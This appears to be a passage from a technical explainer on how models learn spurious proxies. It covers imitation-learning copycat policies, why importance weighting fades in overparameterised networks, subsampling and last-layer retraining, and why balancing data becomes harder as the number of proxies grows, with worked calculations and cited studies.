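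Agents that learn from demonstrations have a similar problem. In imitation learning, a model learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's next action. Experts often repeat their previous action, so predicting a repeat is correct most of the time. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. On the recording, a policy that always repeats the previous action makes only one mistake, when the light turns green and the expert pulls away. If that policy drives the car, the car stays stopped even after the light changes.

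The counterexamples here are the moments when the expert's action changes. Let $m$ be their share of the data, and suppose that copying the previous action has an error of 1 at each of them and 0 elsewhere. If the policy that drives best has an average error of $e$ on the recordings, training favours copying whenever

$$m<e$$

This is the same comparison that decided between the two rules in the 1,000-example dataset. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a rigorous proof, since some third policy might drive better than copying and also fit the data better. Their remedy is to give the changes more weight:

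1. Train a small network to predict the expert's next action from previous actions alone, without any images.
2. Measure its squared error at each moment of the recordings. A large error means that copying fails there.
3. Give a large weight to the moments with the largest errors and a weight of 1 to the rest, or let the weights rise smoothly with the error.
4. Train the driving policy on the images with these weights.

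Nobody has to label the important moments, because they are the ones where a model that can use only the proxy fails. Wen and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on the hardest set of routes in a standard benchmark. The table gives the percentage of test drives that the policies completed, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Training method | With speed | Without speed |
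|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Recent images, equal weights | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Recent images, extra weight where copying fails | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| Recent images, plus 120,000 queries to the expert | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| Recent images, extra weight on the policy's own errors | 3.0 | 10.0 |

When the policy was given the car's speed, adding recent images made the equally weighted version worse, because the images revealed what the car had just been doing. The extra weight repaired this damage but brought no clear gain over using the current image alone. When the policy was not given the speed, it needed recent images to estimate it, and the extra weight improved its results by 11 percentage points. The reweighted policy even did better than a method that could query the expert about what to do in new situations.

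As the last row shows, giving extra weight to whatever the policy gets wrong performed very poorly here, even though it is a standard technique. Wen and colleagues don't establish why. A policy may make large errors at moments that are simply hard to predict, and giving those moments more weight won't necessarily discourage copying. Selecting low-return mazes had a similar flaw because it filled the buffer with unsolvable levels.

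When the moments of change were weighted too heavily, the policy also had problems. It learned too little from ordinary driving and sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. Wen and colleagues say that suitable weights were easy to find by trial and error, and that the same settings worked in several environments. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, instead designed a network architecture to avoid the copying habit, and report better results than earlier methods in CARLA and simulated robotics tasks.

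Reweighting also depends on the quality of the demonstrations. If a human driver jerks the wheel by accident, earlier actions won't predict it, so the method would give that mistake a large weight. Wen and colleagues did not run into this problem, but their demonstrations all came from computer-controlled experts.

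## Why can a large network fit weighted data and still use the proxy?

A network that fits every training example has zero weighted error, whether it follows the proxy or the intended feature. Which one it follows then depends on which perfect fit the training algorithm tends to reach.

### The maximum-margin separator

The best-understood case is a linear classifier on *separable* data, meaning that some straight boundary puts every training example on the correct side. The two answers are $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the classifier answers with the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. The margin of an example is $y\,\theta\cdot x$, which is positive if the answer is right. The usual training loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$. It never reaches zero, so once the classifier separates the data, training can always lower the loss by scaling up $\theta$, even though the boundary depends only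 on the direction of $\theta$.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain what happens to that direction, using a theorem that Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. Under gradient descent, it converges to the *maximum-margin separator*, which keeps the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible:

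$$\hat\theta_{\text{MM}}=\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\;\min_i\;y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$$

This formula contains no weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as putting three copies of it in the dataset, and extra copies in the same place don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest point. The same holds for any positive weights.

Suppose each photograph has two features, a proxy of size 4 and an intended feature of size 1, because the background fills most of the picture. After we multiply by the label, an ordinary photograph lies at $(4,1)$ and a counterexample at $(-4,1)$. A classifier with parameter $a$ for the proxy and $b$ for the intended feature has margins of $4a+b$ and $b-4a$ on these photographs. The smaller margin is largest when $a=0$, so the maximum-margin separator uses only the intended feature, even if there is just one counterexample and whatever its weight.

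The weights do matter on the way there. Let $W_o$ and $W_c$ be the total weights of the ordinary photographs and the counterexamples. Once $b$ is large, their pulls on $a$ cancel when $W_o e^{-(4a+b)}=W_c e^{-(b-4a)}$, which gives

$$a=\tfrac18\ln\frac{W_o}{W_c}$$

With 960 ordinary photographs and 40 counterexamples, $a$ settles near 0.40 under equal weights and at 0 when the groups are balanced. But $b$ keeps growing, so the difference in $a$ matters less and less. The unweighted classifier gets the counterexamples wrong until $b$ reaches about 2, after which the two classifiers give the same answers.

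The growth of $b$ is slow, because each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps in total. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a general version for linear classifiers. After $t$ steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log n+D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)$ measures how far the weights $w$ are from $p^*$, a set of weights concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. Weights that favour hard examples can therefore speed up training, but they don't change the classifier that training converges to. Xu and colleagues show that the weights do have a lasting effect when no linear boundary can separate the data.

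### Long training runs with class weights

Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same thing happens in real networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, heavier weights on dogs made the network classify more test images as dogs. This effect then faded, and after 1,000 passes through the data most of the weights made no clear difference.

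The 17 differently weighted models also largely agreed on individual test images. On average, 82% of them gave the same answer, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. Each weighted model's answer was a majority vote over nine seeds, which slightly raises their agreement, but the comparison still suggests that changing the weighting affected the answers no more than changing the seed did.

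Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't restore the effect of weighting, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the theory, since an L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit and dropout doesn't. The theory fits less well with the result for a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. That network still showed an effect after 1,000 passes through the data, and Byrd and Lipton could only speculate about why.

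Vo (2025) got similar results in a smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. With weights from 128:1 to 1:128 on the same two classes, the effect of weighting had disappeared by about the 230th pass. L2 regularisation again restored some of the effect, but only when the training set contained equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one class was 4 to 16 times as common as the other, weighting didn't correct the network's bias towards the common class, with or without L2 regularisation.

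These experiments weighted whole classes, and the photographs had no planted proxy. They show that a network can become insensitive to the class weights, but not which feature it then uses.

### Weights that change during training

Adaptive weights might work where fixed weights fail. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies every method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, including those that update the weights at each step, such as group DRO.

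Their argument is simplest for linear regression with more parameters than examples. If example $i$ has weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$, gradient descent makes the update

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i)$$

Each step only adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable parameter setting fits all the examples. The example weights can affect how the parameters get there, but any run that fits the data ends at that setting. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Plain training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

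The result also holds for very wide networks trained with a squared loss, and adding a small L2 penalty doesn't help. If the regularised network's training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from those of a network trained without weights or a penalty. The weights matter only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

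The proofs assume either a linear model or an extremely wide network whose features hardly change during training, unlike those of ordinary networks. Both must train for a very long time. The proofs also require every weight to stay above zero, which excludes subsampling. A network that trains for long enough must fit an example with a weight of 0.001, but it doesn't have to fit one with a weight of 0.

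### The cost of memorising

None of this explains why the final solution should use the proxy. In the two-dimensional example, it used the intended feature. Sagawa and colleagues, in their 2020 work on overparameterization, propose that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. With or without weights, a network trained on the 1,000-example dataset has to memorise 40 examples if it uses the proxy rule and 50 if it uses the intended rule.

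This preference can be derived for linear models with many noise features, which are random details that differ from one example to the next. To memorise an example, the model puts a large parameter on that example's own noise, which hardly affects its other answers. Each memorised example therefore increases the squared size of the parameters, which the maximum-margin separator keeps as small as possible while giving every example a margin of at least 1. This squared size grows with the number of counterexamples if the model uses the proxy, but with the size of the whole dataset if it uses a noisier intended feature.

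With at least 2,000 ordinary examples for each counterexample and a much cleaner proxy, a sufficiently large model provably misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. In a closely related case, a weighted model without the noise features misclassifies less than a quarter of it.

The experiments on CelebA, with hair colour as the task and gender as the proxy, showed the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups equally and varied only the width of the network. The narrowest network couldn't fit all the training data, and its worst-group error on test images was 25.6%. As the width increased, training error fell to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though average test error improved. In simulated data, the harm from larger models disappeared when the groups were equally common or when the proxy carried no information.

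A model can rely on a proxy even when the intended feature predicts the label almost perfectly. Idrissi and colleagues built a dataset in which the intended feature alone would misclassify about one example in 100 billion. The proxy was less reliable, but its values were four times as large, and each example also had 1,200 noise features. Plain logistic regression relied on the proxy and used the noise to memorise the examples where the proxy was wrong.

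Extending the two-dimensional example shows why. Give each photograph a detail of size 30 that no other photograph shares. A classifier can use this detail to make up any shortfall between the margin that the two shared features provide and the required margin of 1. For 960 ordinary photographs and 40 counterexamples, the maximum-margin separator minimises

$$a^2+b^2+\frac{960}{900}(1-4a-b)^2+\frac{40}{900}(1+4a-b)^2$$

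The last two terms penalise memorising. A larger $a$ reduces the shortfall for 960 photographs and increases it for only 40. New photographs don't have the memorised details, so the classifier can use only $a$ and $b$ to classify them, and it gets a new counterexample right only if $b-4a$ is positive.

| Distinct training photographs | Proxy parameter $a$ | Intended parameter $b$ | Margin of a new counterexample |
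|---|---|---|---|
| 960 ordinary, 40 counterexamples, with any positive weights | 0.178 | 0.181 | −0.53 |
| 40 ordinary, 40 counterexamples | 0 | 0.082 | 0.08 |
| 960 ordinary, 960 counterexamples | 0 | 0.681 | 0.68 |

Repeating each counterexample 24 times gives the result in the first row, because the copies share the same detail, which the classifier needs to memorise only once. Subsampling and adding new counterexamples both remove the proxy, because they change how many distinct photographs of each kind the classifier has to fit. Adding new counterexamples also gives a much larger margin.

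### Stopping early and regularising strongly

If the weights stop mattering once the network has fitted all the training data, a developer can stop training before that point or use a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. Experiments by Idrissi and colleagues help test this. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with many settings and separately examined the runs with weak regularisation and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, averaged over their four datasets.

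| Method | Best settings | Weak regularisation, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 |
| Subsampling | 78.8 | 77.3 |

Balanced sampling lost 12 points, but plain training also lost more than 9, so most of the drop isn't specific to weighting. Balanced sampling's advantage over plain training shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3. This is a milder failure than the theory predicts for unlimited training.

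Idrissi and colleagues found that the best settings for balanced sampling were often extreme. On Waterbirds, the best run used the strongest L2 penalty they tried and stopped after 3 of a possible 360 passes. Stopping this early makes balanced sampling resemble subsampling, because the network has seen every counterexample several times but only some of the ordinary examples. They estimate that their best balanced-sampling model for CelebA had seen 44% of the majority examples.

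Sagawa and colleagues found that strong regularisation improved worst-group error in large models but worsened average error. The developer also has to choose the penalty strength or the stopping time, and Byrd and Lipton object that neither has any obvious connection to the target distribution the weights are supposed to represent.

Regularisation can increase a model's use of the proxy. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied models trained with equal weights and a squared loss. They kept the background of a picture, swapped in an unrelated object, and measured whether the model's output still varied with the original label. Unpenalised linear regression with more examples than parameters shows no such dependence on average. Adding an L2 penalty creates this dependence, which at first grows with the penalty and disappears only when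 the penalty is so strong that the outputs shrink towards zero.

They then show that a large model behaves as if it had a penalty even when it has none. In their model, a layer of $p$ fixed random features feeds a trained output layer. Its predictions match those of linear regression with an effective penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

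where $2d$ is the number of input values, $n$ the number of examples, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ describe the linear and non-linear parts of the activation function. If $\lambda=0$, the first part remains, however large $p$ becomes. More examples reduce it. A small trained network in their experiments also kept using the proxy with almost no penalty. These results concern plain training, so they don't contradict the evidence that strong regularisation helps weighted training. But they do mean that a penalty without balanced groups may make matters worse.

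### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling avoids having to choose a penalty, and its results in the table above were barely worse under weak regularisation. It also changes how many examples the network has to memorise. Subsampling keeps 80 of the original 1,000 examples, and a network using the proxy rule would have to memorise 40 of them, compared with only about four for a network using the intended rule.

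On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group error of 15.1% by training a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data. The best network trained on weighted data, which was the narrowest, had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The two networks had almost equal average errors, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampled data, making the network larger reduced both worst-group and average error.

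The gap between weighting and subsampling is much smaller in well-tuned pretrained networks. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group error of 15.7% with balanced sampling and 14.4% with subsampling. So weighting can work in a large network, but they recommend trying subsampling first because it needs less care and is faster.

### Losses under which weights keep their effect

Wang and colleagues blame the loss function. Under an exponential loss, multiplying by a weight $w$ gives

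$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

so the weight only shifts the margin $z$ by a constant. With a weight of 24, the shift is about 3.2, which is large next to a margin of 2 and negligible next to a margin of 1,000. The logistic loss behaves in the same way at large margins. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, roughly as $1/z^\alpha$. Then

$$\frac{w}{z^\alpha}=\frac{1}{(z/w^{1/\alpha})^\alpha}$$

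and the weight rescales the margin by a constant factor, which matters just as much when the margins are large. In linear models trained with this loss, the final direction depends on the weights, and examples with larger weights tend to get larger margins.

The usual importance weights may be too small for this loss. Wang and colleagues analyse two classes, one $\tau$ times as common as the other, with far more features than examples. For $\alpha=1$, their guarantee of low error on balanced test data requires a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the rare class, instead of the usual $\tau$. At an imbalance of 10 to 1, that is about 1,000 instead of 10. In the same setting, they prove that the maximum-margin separator has an error of at least one eighth when the imbalance is severe.

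They also trained neural networks past the point of 100% training accuracy, on images of cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1 and on 2% of CelebA. Weighting the data made little difference with the standard loss but improved accuracy with the new one, and larger-than-usual weights improved it further. The new loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9 percentage points. However, early stopping helped both losses, and standard training on subsampled data was also strongly competitive. The new loss is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to keep all the data and train to a perfect fit, but it has more settings to tune.

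### Retraining the last layer

A network that bases its answers on the proxy may still have learned to detect the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. A network trained without counterexamples had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% with the usual mixed backgrounds and 94% with grey ones, nearly matching a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

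They therefore keep most of the network and retrain only the end of it:

1. Train the whole network with equal weights.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels and subsample them so that the groups are equal.
4. Train a new last layer on these examples, with a penalty that encourages it to use few features.
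5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets, and average the resulting layers.

Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. The original training needs no group labels. Despite its name, the method is closer to subsampling than to weighting, because the new last layer learns from balanced, distinct examples. Hill and colleagues similarly found that last-layer retraining helps only if the held-out groups are better balanced than the training groups.

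The method can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images that paired a simple digit with a second, harder picture. When the digit always predicted the answer, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training a new last layer recovered the intended feature well if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% of the training images were counterexamples, a new last layer could recover the car-or-truck feature too.

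Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on a large image classifier's preference for texture over shape. Among images whose shape and texture conflicted, the share that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas a network trained from scratch on images without reliable texture reached 81.4%.

### Pretrained models and short training runs

The maximum-margin argument describes the end of very long training, and developers often stop long before that. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, its answers took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, and at that point the weights still had a clear effect.

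Pretraining also changes the starting point. In the analysis by Zhai and colleagues, the final model depends on the initial parameters and the training examples but not on the example weights, so they suggest pretraining on large datasets as one way to improve results on rare groups. The Waterbirds networks that recognised birds on grey backgrounds had also started from pretrained parameters. If a pretrained model can already detect the intended feature, fine-tuning only has to make the model use it. These results don't rule out that the model also starts with a strong preference for the proxy.

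The mechanism suggests that weights should usually keep some influence on current language models, which may see each fine-tuning example only once or a few times. A model can't have memorised an example before seeing it, so a high loss on a counterexample during the first pass is evidence that the model is using the proxy. This is an inference from the theory and from experiments on much smaller models.

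Whether a large model memorises the counterexamples also depends on how the developer applies the weights. If the dataset contains 24 copies of each counterexample, the model trains on each one 24 times in a single pass, and could memorise them while it is still seeing most ordinary examples for the first time.

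## Why does balancing get harder as the number of features grows?

Waterbirds has one known proxy, but real data usually contain several. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* describes UrbanCars, a set of car images with two proxies, the background and a second object in the picture, and therefore eight groups. Each additional two-valued proxy doubles the number of groups. The importance weights for separate proxies also multiply, so a few rare examples can end up with nearly all the weight.

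### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* of a weighted dataset is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal, and it is 1 when one example has all the weight. In the 1,000-example dataset with balanced groups, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 6,510, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/6,510, or about 154. The 40 counterexamples account for 6,250 of the sum of squares.

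Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, relate this to the distance between the two distributions. If $\rho$ is the average squared weight under the training distribution, the effective sample size of $n$ examples is about $n/\rho$. They also show that for any quantity between −1 and 1, such as a 0-or-1 error, the weighted average has an expected squared error of at most $4\rho/n$. With one proxy, $\rho$ is only 6.5, so a developer can make up for the smaller effective sample size by collecting six or seven times as much data.

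### Ten proxies

Suppose instead that the data contain ten proxies. Each agrees with the correct answer on 96% of examples, and for a given answer they fail independently of one another. With two possible answers and ten two-valued proxies, there are $2^{11}=2{,}048$ groups. To give every group the same share, the developer weights each example by the product of ten factors, one per proxy. The factor is 0.52 if the proxy agrees with the correct answer and 12.5 if it fails.

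| Proxies that fail | Expected number in 1,000 examples | Share of the balanced target | Weight of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 665 | 0.1% | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 277 | 1.0% | 0.035 |
| 2 | 52 | 4.4% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6 | 11.7% | 20 |
| 4 or more | 0.4 | 82.8% | 487 or more |

Most datasets of this size contain no examples from the groups that make up 83% of the target. A group's weight is defined only if the group can occur in the training distribution. These groups can, but their weights have no effect on a dataset that contains no examples from them.

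With ten proxies, the average squared weight is $6.51^{10}$, or about 137 million. The effective fraction of the data therefore falls from 0.154 with one proxy to $0.154^{10}$, about 7 in a billion, so a developer would need about 137 million examples for an effective sample size of one.

Subsampling doesn't avoid the problem. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that making all groups the same size means cutting each one to the size of the smallest, whose few examples may not represent that group well. Here, an example on which all ten proxies fail turns up about once in 95 trillion examples.

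If the developer balanced only one proxy, the other nine would still agree with the answer 96% of the time, and the model could use them instead. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, which Li and colleagues documented in 2023. Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

### How many examples importance sampling needs

The figure of 137 million is too pessimistic for many purposes. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that an accurate weighted estimate takes roughly $e^{D}$ examples, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target distribution $q$ from the training distribution $p$:

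$$D=\sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence $D$ is the average logarithm of the weight over the target. For one proxy, $D$ is $\tfrac12\ln 0.52+\tfrac12\ln 12.5\approx0.94$, which gives $e^{0.94}\approx2.6$ examples. The divergences of independent proxies add, so ten such proxies have a $D$ of about 9.37, which gives $e^{9.37}\approx11{,}700$ examples.

The theorem determines the required sample size only to within a factor of $e^{O(s)}$, where $s$ is the typical variation of the log-weight under the target. With ten proxies, $s$ is about 5, and $e^5$ is about 150. A sample of 11,700 would typically include examples with up to four failing proxies, and those groups make up 38% of the target. Including examples with up to six failures would raise the coverage to 83%, but the developer would need a sample of more than a million to expect even one example with six.

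The two measures differ because effective sample size depends on squared weights, while the divergence depends on their logarithms. About 94% of the average squared weight comes from examples on which nine or ten proxies fail. These make up only 1% of the target and occur about once in 400 billion training examples. An estimate can be nearly right without them, but if one appears, its weight dominates the estimate, and the variance includes that possibility. Logarithms reduce the influence of such extreme weights, so the divergence mostly reflects ordinary target examples, on which about five proxies fail. When the target splits each proxy evenly, as here, the variance-based figure is exactly the square of the divergence-based one.

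An effective sample size calculated from a dataset can be far too high. For a dataset with the first four counts in the table and nothing in the last row, the formula gives about 12, while the true fraction gives 0.000007. The dataset looks usable because the examples with enormous weights are missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, in general, the variance estimated from a sample can look small long before the reweighted estimate is accurate.

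They suggest measuring the heaviest example's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only when this share is small, say below 1%. In the dataset above, the share is more than 11%, and the weights add up to only about 177 instead of about 1,000. The check can still miss a problem if half of the target lies in one group that the sample missed, because the weights of the sampled examples can all look normal.

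### The overlap requirement

Statisticians who study medical treatments without randomised trials have a closely related problem. They compare treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics, so every combination of characteristics has to include some of each. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, examine a strict version of this requirement. Replace the treatment with the correct answer $y$ and the patient's characteristics with the proxies $x$, and it becomes

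$$\eta\le\Pr(y=A\mid x)\le1-\eta\quad\text{for every combination } x$$

for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. Researchers include many characteristics to make the comparison fair, just as a cautious developer would include every suspected proxy. But the more features they include, the better those features jointly predict the treatment, or the answer.

With one proxy, the requirement that every combination of proxy values leave at least an $\eta$ chance of either answer holds for $\eta=0.04$. If ten independent proxies each give odds of 24 to 1 and all indicate A, the combined odds in favour of A are $24^{10}$ to 1, or about 63 trillion to 1. To meet the same 4% requirement, the ten proxies could each agree with the answer at most 58% of the time.

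D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits the total information the features carry about the treatment, and that this limit doesn't rise with the number of features. As features are added, the average feature can therefore contribute less information that the others don't already provide. The limit is a property of the distribution, so collecting more data from the same source doesn't relax it.

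A common remedy is to discard examples from regions without overlap. The remaining share is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier divided by $\eta$. A rule that follows the majority of the ten proxies errs about once in 89,000 examples, so for $\eta=0.04$ at most 0.03% of the data would remain.

Proxies this reliable are an extreme case. If each of ten independent proxies agreed with the answer on 60% of examples, full balance would preserve 66% of the sample size. With a hundred such proxies, it would preserve less than 2%.

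### Words as proxies

Language data have thousands of features that each predict the answer a little. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The word "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences. They accept that a developer who only wants accurate classification should use the correlation, but in data meant to test or train understanding, they want each word to occur equally often with every label.

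Collecting more data from the same source won't produce that balance. Suppose a word is equally common with both labels, but annotators discard a share $r$ of the examples that pair it with one label. The other label's share of the word's remaining examples then rises from a half to $1/(2-r)$, however many examples they collect. If $r$ is a half, that share is two thirds. A larger dataset also makes slight biases easier to detect. If a word occurs with one label 52% of the time, the deviation from 50% is 0.4 standard errors after 100 occurrences and 4 after 10,000.

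Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, and found a very large number of significant correlations between words and labels. They also gave a trained model single words as input. Words with the strongest statistical link to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with the weakest link. Single-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

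Negation illustrates how hard this kind of balance is to achieve. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) analyses a toy grammar of restaurant reviews, in which a favourable review can read "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing" and an unfavourable one "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious". If 10% of the favourable reviews and 40% of the unfavourable ones contain a negation, "isn't" is 4 times as common in unfavourable reviews as in favourable ones, and "delicious" is 2.25 times as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones.

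Making negation equally common in positive and negative reviews would remove its correlation with the label, but words like "delicious" would still be correlated with the label. To remove both correlations, half the reviews of each kind must contain a negation, so "isn't disappointing" has to be as common as "is delicious". Reweighting the data this way would roughly halve the effective sample size, and Eisenstein notes that a larger grammar requires more such conditions. Even then, adding "not" to a review would reverse its meaning, so a word that is uninformative by itself can still affect the correct label.

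In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words is too little and potentially too much. Their example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does. It would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

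Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn from these phrases, because their sentiment depends only on the pair. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

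They also doubt that developers should want a perfectly balanced dataset, because it would keep a model from learning the likely assumptions that readers rely on when context is incomplete, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. They make an exception for social biases, and they accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization.

The argument about lost signal rules out balancing every feature, but a developer with a list of proxies needs to balance only those. In the ten-proxy example, full balance leaves the intended feature as informative as before. The difficulty in language is deciding what belongs on the list, since "not good" is a word pair that a model can memorise but also part of the text's meaning. Eisenstein concludes that this decision takes knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the sentiment of a film review should change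 with a negation but not with the actors' names.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested this distinction with balanced data. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they added to some sentence pairs. The other feature was word overlap between the two sentences, which is relevant to whether one follows from the other but doesn't settle it. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained models only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested them on both kinds. Accuracy was similar on both kinds for the exclamation marks, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones. Low-overlap pairs often require different knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold, and balancing the labels doesn't teach it.

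### X-rays from two hospitals

Balancing can work poorly even with a single proxy. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four public datasets, treating each dataset as one hospital. Disease rates differ between the datasets, with pneumonia appearing in 6.8% of the images in one and 1.3% in another. If a developer merges these two, the hospital becomes a proxy for the disease. The hospital is also easy to detect, since a network could identify which of the four datasets an image came from 73% of the time using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

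Each of the 108 comparisons tested two networks, one trained on data from a single hospital and the other on data from two, using test data from both hospitals. Adding the second hospital made the training data more like the test data, but in 47 cases it lowered accuracy on the worst of the four groups formed by combining hospital and diagnosis. In 37 of these cases, accuracy rose in the groups where the hospital predicts the right diagnosis and fell in the others, as it would if the network were using the hospital as a shortcut.

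They then discarded images, mostly of patients without the disease, until the disease was equally common in both hospitals.

| Effect of adding the second hospital | Cases | Effect of then balancing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy fell | 47 | Better than unbalanced data in 45 cases, of which 33 also beat the single hospital |
| Worst-group accuracy improved | 61 | Worse than unbalanced data in 26 cases |

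Part of the problem is that balancing discards training data. Models trained on balanced data from two hospitals did worse than models trained on data from one in 27% of all cases, but in only 16% when Compton and colleagues kept the number of training images the same. In theory, they add, balancing can also fall short because a disease that is equally common in both hospitals overall can still be related to the hospital among images that look alike.

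They didn't try weights, which would have kept all the images, and they didn't use worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training. The stopping criterion may have affected the results, as it did in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. The results therefore probably understate what careful balancing can do.

### Does a developer need full balance?

The ten-proxy calculation assumes that the proxies fail independently, but real ones often don't. Water, waves and boats, for example, tend to appear in the same photographs. If all ten proxies always succeeded or failed together, they would amount to a single proxy, and the effective sample size would again be 154. If they formed two independent sets of five, it would be about 24. The results of D'Amour and colleagues likewise restrict strongly correlated features much less. But the correlated case is easier only because the target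 leaves out the combinations that never occur. If waves later appear without boats, or boats without waves, the training data won't have determined which of them the model should ignore.

A developer might also replace the features with a summary. Statisticians call a summary a *balancing score* if the individual features provide no further information about the treatment once the summary is known. In the ten-proxy example, the number of proxies that indicate A is a balancing score, and using it reduces the 2,048 groups to 22.

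However, a score doesn't supply the missing examples. Even the most favourable target in which the proxies carry no information provides only one effective example for every 42,000 in the dataset. That target consists mostly of examples where the proxies split five to five. A score helps much more when the features all reflect one underlying cause, and each value of that cause appears with every answer. In the X-ray data, that cause is the hospital, so a developer can balance four groups instead of thousands of pixels.

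With one proxy, a weight far short of full balance was enough to make training favour the intended rule over the proxy. Partial balancing works much less well with ten proxies. Each one fails on about 40 of the 1,000 examples, but their majority vote almost certainly fails on none. If so, the majority vote is a proxy with no counterexamples in the data, and no choice of weights can favour the intended rule over it.

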